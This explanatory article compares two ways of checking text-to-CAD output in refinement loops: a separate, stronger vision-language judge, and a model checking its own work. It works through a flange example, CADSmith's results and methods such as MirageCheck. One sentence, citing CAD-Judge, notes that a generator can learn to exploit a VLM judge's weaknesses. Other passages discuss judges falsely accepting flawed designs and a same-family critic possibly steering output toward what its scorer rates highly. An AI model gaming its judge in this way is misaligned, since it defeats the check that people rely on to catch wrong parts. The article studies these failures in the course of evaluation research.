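# Using a separate, stronger vision-language model to judge 3D designs during refinement

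## What a judge does in a refinement loop

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs store an object as exact geometry that a workshop can machine or print. In a text-to-CAD system, a language model, called the generator, reads a written description and writes code that builds the object. The first attempt often contains mistakes, so many of these systems work in rounds. After the generator produces a design, software draws pictures of it, called renders, from chosen camera positions. A judge inspects the renders and accepts the design, scores it or lists its faults. Unless the design is accepted, the generator then writes a new version. The judge is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

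In single-model refinement, the same model generates, criticises and revises the 3D design. Other systems use a separate, often stronger, model as the judge, because a model may approve its own mistakes.

### One part through the loop

For example, a prompt might ask for a flange, the flat ring that joins two lengths of pipe. The flange is a disc 80 mm across and 10 mm thick, with a 20 mm hole through the centre and six 6.6 mm holes for M6 bolts, evenly spaced on a circle 60 mm in diameter. A generator might write it in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. The code below is modelled on the plates and discs in CadQuery's *Examples* and places the bolt holes with `polarArray`, a command from the *API Reference* that sets points around a circle.

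```
flange = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .circle(40).extrude(10)        # disc, 80 mm across
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .hole(20)                      # central hole
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .polarArray(30, 0, 360, 6)     # six points, radius 30 mm
    .hole(6.6)                     # bolt holes
)
```

A geometry kernel turns this code into a shape. The kernel is the software in a CAD program that computes exact solids and can report their dimensions, volume and validity. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the generator and there is no shape to judge. If the code runs, the solid may still be wrong. Suppose the code places the flange's six bolt holes 28 mm from the centre instead of 30 mm. The kernel reports a valid solid, and the renders show a disc with six holes. But the holes are 2 mm out of place and each bolt has only 0.6 mm of play, so the flange will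 not bolt to its mating part.

The judge receives the prompt and the renders, and sometimes the code or the kernel's measurements. To be useful, it should identify a specific fault, such as a bolt circle that measures 56 mm instead of the 60 mm specified in the prompt. The generator then changes one number, and the judge checks the new solid. This repeats until a stopping rule ends the loop.

In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) ran a loop of this kind on 97 design problems, including plates with bolt circles. Their judge, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks at three views of a design and returns a match score between 0 and 1 and lists of missing and incorrect features. The generator gets up to three revisions, and the loop stops early if a combined score reaches 0.92. The judge's match score makes up only a fifth of the combined score, and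 automatic checks make up the rest. A design with a perfect score on the automatic checks can therefore end the loop with a match score of just 0.6.

In other systems, the judge's verdict determines whether refinement continues. *ArtisanCAD* (2026) shows the judge eight views of the design and repeats the loop until the design passes or reaches the round limit. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) uses a pass-or-fail verdict and allows at most five refinements.

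### Preferring one's own work and missing one's own errors

Studies of biased judges cover two tasks, and results from one may not carry over to the other. In one of them, comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others' outputs of equal quality. Equal quality matters because a strong model that votes for its own answer may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures bias as how much more likely a judge is to vote for its own inferior answer than for an equally inferior answer from another model.

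In a refinement loop, the judge usually sees one flange and has to decide whether it is correct. Self-confirmation bias is a model's tendency to accept its own errors as correct when it checks its own work. A model could have this bias without any self-preference. It might rate its own flange no higher than another model's equally flawed one, but still pass the flange with the 56 mm bolt circle because it misreads the prompt the same way when checking the design as it did when making it.

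A judge's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs it approves, is the quantity to watch. A high rate does not prove self-confirmation, since the judge may be lenient with every model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the two explanations in a study of VLMs that answer questions about medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote them. Each check took place in a fresh context, where the judge saw the output but not the conversation that produced it. After errors that fool every judge are accounted for, a self-confirming judge should accept its own errors more often than other models' errors, while a merely lenient judge should accept both equally often.

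Using an outside judge removes self-confirmation, but it doesn't fix leniency if that judge is also lenient. A judge from the same model family is an in-between case because models in a family may share blind spots. A family consists of models from one developer or lineage that share training data, methods or components.

### Looking right and measuring right

To test such systems, researchers compare the finished part with a reference model of the correct one. They mostly use three scores.

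Chamfer distance is an average gap between two surfaces. Software scatters points over both surfaces, measures the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, and averages the results, so lower means closer. *TraceCAD* (2026) squares the distances, while *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides them by the size of the part, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable. An average can also hide a large error in one spot, so *TraceCAD* adds the Hausdorff distance, which is the single largest gap. Chamfer distance can also exaggerate errors. *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (2019) shows two chairs with equally large wrong portions but very different Chamfer distances, because the stray material lies further away in one of them.

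Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume two solids share divided by the volume they cover together. Identical solids score 1.

F1 at a distance threshold measures how much of the surface is in the right place. At a 1 mm threshold, precision is the share of the generated surface within 1 mm of the reference, and recall is the share of the reference surface within 1 mm of the generated part. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

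On the flange, these scores stay high even when the bolt holes are misplaced or missing. With all six bolt holes 2 mm out of place, IoU is still about 0.97. With no bolt holes, IoU is about 0.96 and F1 at 1 mm is about 0.95. The scores drop so little because the holes, though essential to the part, take up little of its volume or surface.

Chen and colleagues calculated that halving a faulty feature's size in every direction reduces its effect on IoU and Chamfer distance to about an eighth, and its effect on F1 to about a quarter. Their own score instead compares the lines of engineering drawings, where even a small hole has a complete outline. Among 1,188 parts from existing CAD generation agents, 18.9% of those with an IoU of at least 0.95 scored below 0.95 on the drawings. Only 1.2% of the parts that did well on the drawings fell short on IoU.

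Rescaling both shapes to a standard size before comparing them hides errors in size, because a 10 mm box and a 100 mm box then get the same score. Barkley and colleagues therefore compare parts in millimetres.

A working loop normally has no reference part to compare the design with. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* that several different designs can satisfy the same text prompt. So the judge has to rely on the renders, the code and whatever the kernel can report.

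Dimensions are hard to judge from renders. In De Curtò and colleagues' work, the judge receives images 384 pixels wide. Even if the flange filled that width, a millimetre would span fewer than five pixels, and a 6.0 mm bolt hole would be less than three pixels narrower than a 6.6 mm one. A flange with every dimension halved looks identical to the full-size one if the camera moves in to fit it. A view from above doesn't show the thickness.

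The two kinds of error can also occur separately. In examples from *Pointer-CAD v2* (2026), one earlier system produces plausible shapes with slightly wrong dimensions, while another follows the specified dimensions but omits parts or builds them incorrectly. The kernel can detect dimensional errors directly. Mallis and colleagues write small programs that query the solid for its face counts, dimensions, areas and volumes. For the flange, such a program could check for six cylindrical faces with a radius of 3.3 mm whose axes lie 30 mm from the centre.

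### Why false acceptance matters most

A judge does more harm by accepting a wrong design than by rejecting a correct one. If it rejects a correct design, the generator tries again and the loop uses an extra round. The needless revision might spoil the design, but a loop that keeps its best-scoring version, like the one by de Curtò and colleagues, limits that damage. If the judge accepts a wrong design, the loop ends and returns it.

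Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this asymmetry in ordinary programming, where a set of automatic tests serves as the judge. A model writes programs until one passes. Extra attempts make up for false rejections, but they don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct, so false acceptances limit accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes. When the researchers penalized each wrong program that was accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing time.

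A simple formula gives the value of a judge:

gain = share of accepted outputs that are correct − the generator's own accuracy

This is the "verifier gain" that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced. To calculate the first term, let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *b* the share of correct outputs the judge accepts, and *a* its false-acceptance rate. Then

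share correct = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose the generator gets 60 flanges in 100 right and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is 54. If the judge also accepts 70% of the wrong ones, 28 bad flanges get through, and about 66% of the accepted flanges (54 of 82) are correct. If it accepts 30% of the wrong ones, only 12 get through, and about 82% of the accepted flanges (54 of 66) are correct. The table adds other judges for the same generator. The last column assumes that every round is a fresh attempt with the same odds and that the loop runs until the judge accepts something.

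| Correct parts accepted | Wrong parts accepted | Accepted parts that are correct | Gain (percentage points) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 22 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 70% | 68% | 8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 40 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 0 | 1.1 |

Eliminating the first judge's false rejections raises the result from 66% to 68%. A judge that rejects half of the good parts but never accepts a bad one delivers only correct flanges, though it takes about two extra rounds. The judge in the last row occasionally rejects a part but doesn't improve the result. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the rule in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a part is correct by *b*/*a*, so the odds don't change when the two rates are equal.

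A false-acceptance rate of 70% is plausible. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 71.0% when six models checked their own answers. Those were small open models reading medical images, so the result is weak evidence of how well a leading model would judge a flange.

A judge can agree with human inspectors most of the time and still fail to reject bad parts. If 80 of 100 parts are correct, a judge that accepts every part agrees with a perfect inspector 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures the agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts every part scores 0.

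The false-acceptance rate in the formula has to be measured on the mistakes of the generator in question, because a judge that spots other models' errors may still miss its own. The formula also assumes that all parts are equally hard. If the generator instead always gets half of the parts right and succeeds on only 20% of attempts at the other half, its accuracy is still 60%. But the hard parts now go through more wrong attempts, any of which the judge may accept, so the better judge's 82% drops to about 71% when the loop runs until acceptance. The formula also leaves out the effect of good comments, which can make a revision more likely to be right than a fresh attempt.

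### Three answers to the problem

Barkley and colleagues use a stronger VLM as the judge instead of the generator, so the model that made an error does not also have to find it. Jin and colleagues keep a single model but make it check more carefully by having it examine one revealing visual detail without seeing its earlier answer. Mallis and colleagues measure the solid itself and rely as little as possible on visual judgment.

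Which of these is best depends on four factual questions. Do models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, or are they equally lenient with both? Does any such bias grow over successive rounds? If an outside judge helps, is that because it is a different model from the designer or because it is a stronger one? Can any VLM judge 3D shape well enough for the choice of judge to matter?

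## The case for a separate, stronger judge

Suppose the flange prompt had asked for holes to take M6 bolts without giving a diameter. A generator that has learned the wrong clearance size might make the holes 6.0 mm wide, which leaves the bolts no room. If the same model then judges the part, it finds six holes in the right places and accepts their diameter. Measuring the holes exactly doesn't help, because the model compares the measurement with the same wrong size.

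The main argument for a separate judge is that a model checking its own design draws on the same training it used to make the design, so it tends to miss the same errors again. If it got a size wrong, for example, another model may have learned the correct one.

The argument is weaker for random slips, such as writing 28 where the plan had 30. A model is unlikely to make the same slip twice, so it has a fair chance of catching one when it checks its own work. Systematic errors, such as using the wrong bolt clearance, tend to recur no matter how many times the model checks.

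A stronger judge also probably makes fewer systematic errors, and it can follow longer programs and make out finer detail in renders.

### Difference and strength

A judge can help by being different from the generator or by being stronger, and these two advantages are easy to confuse. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the difference. The earlier generator gets 60 of 100 flanges right, and its 40 failures are split evenly between slips and systematic errors. Each judge accepts 90% of the correct flanges, passes every systematic error it shares with the generator, and misses a fixed share of the other errors.

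| Judge | Systematic errors shared | Other errors overlooked | Wrong flanges accepted (of 40) | Accepted flanges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 20 of 20 | 20% | 24 | 69% |
| Equally able, another family | 10 of 20 | 20% | 16 | 77% |
| Stronger, same family | 15 of 20 | 5% | 16 | 77% |
| Stronger, another family | 10 of 20 | 5% | 12 | 82% |

The unrelated judge of equal ability and the stronger, related judge do equally well, but for different reasons. Someone who tried only the stronger, related judge would see a rise from 69% to 77% and couldn't tell how much of it came from the judge's greater strength. With these figures, a stronger judge that still shared all 20 systematic errors would reach only 72%.

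A separate judge also needs to see the original prompt. If it receives only the generator's interpretation, it inherits any misreading, even if it is a more capable model and very different from the generator.

### How CADSmith works

Barkley and colleagues designed CADSmith, which they released in March 2026, around this argument. Claude Sonnet writes the code, and Claude Opus, a stronger model from the same developer, Anthropic, judges the result. One of their test prompts describes a shaft coupling with two flanges 50 mm across, a narrower hub between them and a 14 mm bore through the middle. It has six bolt holes on a 38 mm circle and a keyway, which is a slot in the wall of the bore. Five agents, each with one job, handle such a prompt in turn:

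1. The Planner turns the prompt into a structured plan that lists the components, the target dimensions and constraints such as the number of holes. It writes no code.
2. The Coder writes a CadQuery program from the plan. It can draw on a reference with 155 entries on CadQuery commands and on 28 worked examples.
3. The Executor, which uses no language model, runs the program. It collects the kernel's measurements: volume, outer dimensions, centre of mass, the numbers of faces, edges and corners, and whether the solid is valid.
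4. The Validator, which contains the Opus judge, passes or fails the part and explains any fault.
5. The Refiner rewrites the code in response to the judge's comments.

The agents work in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a repair agent handles crashes. It receives the error message, along with advice from a list of 25 common failures, and tries up to three times to fix the code. The outer loop handles wrong shapes. When the judge fails a part, the Refiner writes a new version and the Executor runs it.

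The judge receives four inputs: the original prompt, the code, the kernel's measurements and an image with three views of the part. The first view shows the whole shape from above one corner, the second is from behind and steeply above to show holes in the top face, and the third is from the front and nearly level. Each view is about 800 pixels wide, roughly twice the width in de Curtò and colleagues' system. The judge has instructions to count the holes in the renders, compare the outer dimensions with the prompt and confirm that every requested feature appears in both the code and the views. If the kernel finds the solid invalid, the part fails whatever the judge's verdict.

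The flange from the previous section shows why the judge needs more than the measurements. When its bolt holes are 2 mm out of place, none of the measurements in CADSmith's list change. The volume, outer dimensions and number of faces stay the same, and the symmetry of the holes keeps the centre of mass in place. The error is visible only in the code and the renders, and is much easier to spot in the code. On the coupling, a missing keyway would leave the outer dimensions unchanged and alter the volume by about 1.5%, but the prompt gives no target volume to compare against.

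The judge has a partly independent view of the task. It receives the user's prompt instead of the Planner's version, so it can catch errors in how the plan interprets the prompt. But it also receives the generator's code, which may bias it toward the generator's interpretation of the part.

An escalation rule keeps the loop from getting stuck. The judge receives its earlier comments, and if the same fault persists, it must recommend a different way to build the part instead of repeating its advice. The Refiner receives the history of attempts, and from the third round on it has instructions to rethink the whole approach.

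### Results on 100 parts

Barkley and colleagues wrote 100 prompts and built a correct reference part for each by hand. Fifty of the parts are simple shapes such as boxes and cones, 25 are engineering parts such as brackets and gears, and 25 are complex parts that take five to fifteen operations to build. They compared the full system with a version whose judge gets no images and with a single attempt by Sonnet, made without a plan, reference material, a judge or revisions.

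The table gives the mean Chamfer distance, calculated here from squared distances in millimetres. The figures for the 75 easier parts are derived from the published averages.

| Version | All 100 parts | 25 complex parts | 75 easier parts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 28.37 | not reported | not reported |
| Judge without images | 18.19 | 49.68 | about 7.7 |
| Full system | 0.74 | 1.42 | about 0.5 |

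Some individual gains are large. F1 rose from 0.168 with the single attempt to 0.995 with the full system on one simple shape, and from 0.037 to 0.943 on one complex part. In both cases, Sonnet's single attempt ran without error but produced the wrong shape.

The median Chamfer distance changed much less, from 0.55 for the single attempt to 0.48 for both versions with a judge. So the large differences in the means come from a small number of badly wrong parts.

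On the easier parts, removing the images makes the mean about 15 times worse, judging by Barkley and colleagues' own averages, although they say the version without images "performs comparably" there. That version has a mean of 18.19 over 100 parts, for a total of 1,819. The 25 complex parts average 49.68 and account for 1,242 of the total, which leaves 577 for the other 75 parts, or about 7.7 each. The same 75 parts average about 0.5 in the full system. One part failed to run in the version without images, but leaving it out of the averages would only move the 7.7 to between 7.6 and 8.1.

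So the two versions can be comparable only on typical parts. One easy part with its surface about 20 mm out of place would be enough to produce the whole gap. The images seem to have prevented a few large failures, even among easier parts, and made little difference to the other parts.

The gap on the complex parts may also come from a few cases. Without images, the mean Chamfer distance on these parts is 35 times higher, but the mean F1 falls only from 0.85 to 0.74, about what would happen if three of the 25 parts dropped to zero and the rest stayed the same. Barkley and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the generator writes somewhat different code each time, so luck could explain part of the difference.

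### What the judge accepted

Opus accepted 88 of the 100 parts at the first check and the other 12 after one or two revisions. The reported average of 0.13 refinements per part implies that 11 parts needed one revision and one part needed two. No part reached the third round, when the Refiner is instructed to rethink the construction, and the judge's own escalation rule could have applied to at most one part. The experiment therefore gives almost no information about how the loop behaves over many rounds.

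By the end, the judge had approved every part, including some that differ greatly from the reference. Two of the complex parts have F1 scores of only 0.57 and 0.59. Half of the complex parts score 0.886 or less, a score at which roughly a tenth of the surface is more than 1 mm out of place. The prompts specify dimensions and positions in millimetres, so they leave little room for alternative designs. Barkley and colleagues don't say how many of the accepted parts violate their prompts, so we can't calculate the judge's false-acceptance rate.

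CADSmith describes one false acceptance in detail. A frame for a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, passed at the first check. Its F1 was 0.963 and its IoU was 0.985. But small gaps separate the arms from the central hub, so the frame would be useless if manufactured. Like the flange's missing holes, the gaps barely affect the scores and are hard to see in the three views. A set of separate closed pieces can also pass a test for valid solids. If the gaps run all the way through, counting the separate pieces would have exposed the fault, but CADSmith's measurements don't include that count.

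Any judge would have had trouble with those images, so the judge's independence from the generator was not the main problem in this case. Barkley and colleagues suggest providing close-ups of joints, or letting the judge request extra views where it is uncertain. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) describes a system that already goes further, giving its image judge 21 views, including close-ups and X-ray cuts through the inside of the part. Its tasks are also harder, because the assembled parts have to meet requirements in a simulation of physical loads. Current frontier models still fail nearly all of these tasks.

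### The missing comparison

The experiment shows that images help the judge. It doesn't show that a separate judge is better than the generator at judging, because Opus is the judge in both versions that have one, and Sonnet, the generator, never judges its own work. Sonnet might have caught the same gross errors if it had received the same four inputs.

The improvement over the single attempt doesn't settle the question either, because the version without images adds the plan, the reference material, crash repair and the judge all at once. Any of these could account for the fall in mean Chamfer distance from 28.37 to 18.19.

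A direct test would keep everything else the same and have Sonnet judge its own parts in a fresh context. Separating the effect of a different judge from the effect of a stronger one would also require a model from another company, about as capable as Sonnet, as a judge. Opus is stronger than Sonnet but belongs to the same family, like the third judge in the invented example, and there is evidence that models from one family share preferences. Researchers have tested judges from different families on other tasks, but CADSmith doesn't include such a test. Barkley and colleagues don't give version numbers for the two models, so it is unclear how much stronger the judge was.

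It would also be useful to test Opus as the generator, because a designer with access to a stronger model could have it write the code instead of checking a weaker model's code. Opus might produce so many more correct first drafts that the choice of judge matters less. A designer who already uses the strongest available model as the generator can't find a stronger judge, so the only reason to use a separate one would be that it differs from the generator.

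The benchmark is probably too easy for comparing judges. The judge rejected only 12 parts at the first check, so two good judges might disagree on just a handful. A useful test would need many more parts that run without error but are wrong.

### What the cited survey supports

Barkley and colleagues claim that a model is biased when it checks its own work, and they cite a survey of research on language models that correct themselves. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts such methods partly by where the feedback comes from. It never uses the term "self-confirmation bias", and it reports no measurement of whether a model accepts its own errors more readily than another model's.

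They do offer more general support, writing that outside feedback is especially useful for "identifying errors that the LLM might not recognize on its own". But they count tools, databases and automatic scores as outside feedback, as well as other models. Their examples there are a code interpreter that returns error messages and a knowledge source that checks facts. The passage therefore supports CADSmith's use of kernel measurements at least as strongly as its use of a second model.

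Pan and colleagues also point out that a model's feedback on its own work has the same limits as the model, such as weak exact arithmetic. This is close to the argument from shared knowledge, although it concerns what a model can't do and doesn't cover any tendency to approve its own work.

The most relevant evidence in the survey comes from a 2023 study of program repair by Olausson and colleagues. They found that feedback quality was the bottleneck, and that repair improved substantially only when the feedback came from expert programmers or from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. This supports using a stronger judge, but it doesn't show that the judge has to be a different model.

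Other work in the survey supports using a single model. Pan and colleagues describe self-correction as effective on many text-generation tasks if the model is powerful enough. They also cite experiments in which several copies of one model debated their answers and did better than a single model correcting itself. The debate should not have helped if shared errors made a model's feedback on copies of itself useless. They add that nobody had yet compared correction strategies thoroughly. The survey supports the view that good feedback matters, but it leaves open whether the generator can supply it.

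### Other systems with a separate judge

Several other 3D systems use one model to generate and another to judge, often for practical reasons. Query2CAD, a 2024 predecessor of CADSmith, used GPT-4 to generate designs and BLIP-2, a much smaller model that describes images, to judge them. Barkley and colleagues criticise this arrangement because BLIP-2's description of a part loses the geometric precision that a correction needs. Although the judge was separate, it was too weak to help much with dimensions.

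*LL3M* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chose models according to what each does well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes code for Blender, a program that artists use to make 3D objects, because it did well on coding benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is the judge because of its ability to analyse images. It looks at five views and suggests fixes, such as moving a chair's legs up until they touch the seat. After the revision, it compares the old and new renders to check whether Claude made each fix. This argument for a separate judge depends on the judge's skill with images and doesn't require it to be the stronger model overall.

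Lu and colleagues show objects that are more detailed and plausible than those from BlenderMCP, in which Claude works alone in a single conversation. But their system also adds a planner and a searchable Blender manual, so the comparison can't isolate the judge's effect. Their ablation study adds agents one at a time and doesn't replace one judge with another. They also found that the judge missed spatial errors, so placing an ice cream in a character's hand took several instructions from the user, while changing a material usually took one.

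*Seek-CAD* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) needed a second model because its generator, a compact version of DeepSeek-R1, can't take images as input. Gemini 2.0 judges renders of the finished part and of each construction step, with earlier steps faded so that the new feature stands out. In a test on 200 parts, removing the images of the intermediate steps worsened the results more than removing the image of the finished part.

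The judge in this system compares pictures of the part with the generator's written reasoning, not with the user's prompt. If the generator misinterprets the prompt but builds the part its reasoning describes, the pictures match the reasoning and the judge has no basis for flagging the error. Although the judge is a separate model, it still relies on the generator's interpretation of the task.

That dependence also has a benefit. When Li and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the judge, the generated part covered 64% of the reference part's volume, down from 75%. A description of each step seems to help the judge interpret the design. A judge that received both the prompt and the reasoning might keep this benefit and still detect a misreading, but they didn't test one.

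The judge found that the pictures matched the reasoning for 67 of 500 parts and didn't match for 374. It gave no definite verdict on the other 59, which the system treats as passes. It rejected about 75% of the parts, compared with 12% at the first check in CADSmith, though the generators and the parts were also very different. People who reviewed the definite verdicts found them "overwhelmingly valid", which is good evidence that Gemini could compare pictures with a description. Their review doesn't show how often the approved parts matched the prompt.

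One round of feedback raised the covered share of the reference volume from 0.62 to 0.72, and a second round raised it only to 0.73. But the chance of getting at least one working program in two tries fell from 77% with no feedback to 72% after one round and 55% after two. The volume scores leave out programs that fail, so some of the apparent gain may come from difficult parts dropping out. Li and colleagues, who settled on a single round, also report a rise in a quality score that Gemini assigns, but this is weak evidence because the generator had just revised the parts to satisfy Gemini.

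They also note that the generator sometimes couldn't work out the right dimensions even when the judge's comments were correct. A stronger judge can't fix that. Pan and colleagues likewise mention that small open models often fail to improve their output even when the feedback is right.

A separate model can also rank finished candidates instead of commenting on one draft. According to *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection* (2026), EvoCAD (2025) uses a VLM to describe many candidate parts and a reasoning model to rank them. The ranking depends on those descriptions, so a gap in a part can't affect it unless the VLM mentions the gap.

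Not every system uses a separate judge. In *BlenderGym*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same VLM to generate edits to 3D scenes and to choose among them, for consistency. But they scored the final results with fixed measures instead, warning of bias when a judge is also part of the system it evaluates. *CRAFT* (November 2026), a CAD system, still describes its visual check as self-correction. *CAD-Judge* (2025) argues against using any VLM as a judge for this work, because VLMs are expensive to run and a generator can learn to exploit their weaknesses.

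## The case for one model that checks its own work

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) is an early and influential version of single-model refinement. One language model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, with no extra training and no second model. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue and code optimization, but mathematics scores hardly moved because the model usually found nothing wrong with its incorrect solutions.

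The case for a separate judge would predict those unnoticed errors, but the model may also have missed them because it had no new information. It reread its own solution with the same broad question of whether the answer was right. On this view, a useful check needs new evidence, a narrower question or a fresh context, and the same model can be given all three. If the flange's code wrongly puts the bolt holes 28 mm from the centre, measuring the bolt circle exposes the error whichever model reads the result.

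### A separate call to the same model

*Procedura* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds many-part objects such as cranes and rovers. One model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, does the planning, coding and criticism. The system first turns the text prompt into a reference picture. The model then writes code for the object part by part, and a refinement loop corrects the result.

Lin and colleagues also worry that a model will approve its own mistakes, but they attribute this to the conversation, which still contains the assumptions the model made while writing the code. Their critic is therefore a separate call to the same model, with its own instructions and none of the coding conversation. This removes the assumptions made while coding, but the critic still shares any that come from the model's training, such as a wrong bolt clearance.

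The critic receives the reference picture, renders of the current object, a key to the part colours and the program. It returns a list of faults ranked high, medium or low, each with the part responsible and a one-sentence fix. It also receives a record of its earlier diagnoses, so it can check whether the last fix worked. The coding agent chooses which views to render, from one to 20. This is a weakness because the critic can't see faults on sides the agent leaves out.

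The software allows exactly one edit per diagnosis and requires up-to-date renders for each new diagnosis. In a version without this rule, the agent made 15 edits based on two diagnoses. The agent can declare success once the critic reports no high-priority faults, but a fixed geometric check prevents this if any visible piece is disconnected from the main body.

On one of the hardest test objects, an armed buggy, the critic detected that the front winch stuck out 1.25 tyre diameters ahead of the axle, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 in the reference picture. The number of high-priority faults fell from four to two before the loop reached its limit. But that count comes from the critic, so it excludes any faults the critic missed.

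Across 36 objects, the refinement loop raised the average quality score from 0.800 to 0.828. Gemini 3.7 Flash was both the critic and the scorer, so the scores could miss any fault that the critic tends to miss. The score from CLIP, a different model that measures how well a picture matches a text, also rose from 81.84 to 82.67, which gives some independent support.

The complete system's advantage over a single attempt also varied by model, which is another reason for caution. With Gemini as generator, critic and scorer, the advantage was 0.065. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol as generator and critic and Gemini still scoring, it was only 0.005. The Gemini critic may be steering designs toward what a Gemini scorer rates highly. But GPT-5.6-sol's single attempts also scored higher than Gemini's, so there may have been less to improve.

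None of this evidence isolates the benefit of calling the critic separately. Lin and colleagues compared their loop with no loop, not with a critic that shares the coding conversation.

### What a second look can add

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where no stronger judge is available and identifies four advantages a model can have when it checks its own work. The paper studies reports, spreadsheets and code instead of 3D objects, but the reasoning carries over to the flange.

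Comparing several attempts at the same task shows where they differ. If seven of ten flange programs put the bolt holes 30 mm from the centre and three put them at 28 mm, the checker can examine that distance. Checking is also more focused than generating, because the model can examine a finished product one claim at a time. It can gather evidence for or against each claim by opening a source file or recalculating a total. The generator had the same tools but no particular reason to use them on that claim. Finally, the checker can use what Zhang and colleagues call skills, which are written advice drawn from past failures. One skill is to compare the years in a growth rate's label with the columns in the formula.

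Their system makes ten attempts at each task. One session investigates the points where the attempts disagree, while another tries to refute the points where they all agree. A new session then weighs both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks. Every version except the single attempt starts from the same ten attempts and can revise the one it picks.

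| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Same tools, but no set procedure or skills | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Full procedure without skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Both investigations in one session | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Full system | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The full system gains more than six points with either model. Access to the tools plus a simple instruction to check and correct accounts for a little over half of that gain. Removing the skills lowers the score by more than two points. Running both investigations in one session lowers it by only 0.8 points, but this doesn't measure the value of a fresh context, because that version still checked the attempts outside the conversations that produced them.

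Extra attempts alone helped very little. Picking the attempt most consistent with the others raised the average by 0.3 points for Gemini and 0.8 for Opus.

The main weakness is errors that all ten attempts share. On one benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten of Opus's attempts agreed on were wrong. When the system only chose among attempts, without revising them, it gained 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and 0.6 where they agreed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the session that challenges agreement missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step.

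This is the systematic error described in the case for a separate judge. If all ten flange programs make the bolt holes 6.0 mm wide, the checker has no disagreement to investigate. A skill with an instruction to look up the standard clearance would expose the mistake, but somebody has to know that the checker needs it. People wrote the skills in the main experiments. In another experiment, Opus started with no skills and wrote its own after reading its failures alongside a grader's verdicts. This raised its scores on new tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. So the model can improve its own checking a great deal, but it first needs reliable outside feedback on where it went wrong.

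Zhang and colleagues left out stronger judges because they couldn't have told how much of any gain came from the judge's ability and how much from their procedure. Their results show that a model can improve on its own first attempt, but not that it checks as well as a stronger model would.

### Turning an answer into a visual test

A model can repeat its mistake even when it starts again in a fresh context. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, models that solved a problem again without seeing their earlier wrong answer made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. This result led Jin and colleagues to develop MirageCheck, which changes the question as well as the context. MirageCheck uses the same VLM throughout and re-examines only answers that it has already accepted.

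The following example is an illustration, since Jin and colleagues tested only medical images. Suppose the prompt asks for a flange with six bolt holes and the code produces five. The model looks at a render, answers that there are six holes and then accepts its own answer. In a new session, without seeing that answer, it counts again and gets five. MirageCheck then takes three steps:

1. Contrast. The model receives both answers but not the picture, and writes a neutral question that would separate them. It might ask whether there is a hole directly opposite the top one. Six evenly spaced holes form opposite pairs, while five don't.
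2. Measure. A new session receives the picture and the question, but neither answer. It reports solid metal opposite the top hole.
3. Bind. The model receives this report and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original. It picks five as the better match, so the system withdraws its acceptance. If it had picked six, the acceptance would have stood.

The second count doesn't act as a vote against the first. It only determines what to look for in the picture.

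The strongest competing method, SGV, has the model describe the visual input before receiving the proposed answer. MirageCheck's false-acceptance rate averaged 44.8% over six models, 14.6 percentage points lower than SGV's 59.4%. The same paper's averages by dataset are 39.5% and 58.9%, a difference of 19.4 points. Both sets of averages cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so they should agree. Since they don't, the smaller difference of 14.6 points is the safer figure.

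MirageCheck accepts fewer wrong answers than ordinary self-checking, but it also rejects more correct ones. On one dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while the share of correct answers rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. For a generator that gets 60% of its flanges right, these rates would raise the share of accepted flanges that are correct from about 64% to 72%. MirageCheck also needs about nine calls to the model per answer, but the extra calls alone don't explain the benefit. On cases where MirageCheck accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76.0%.

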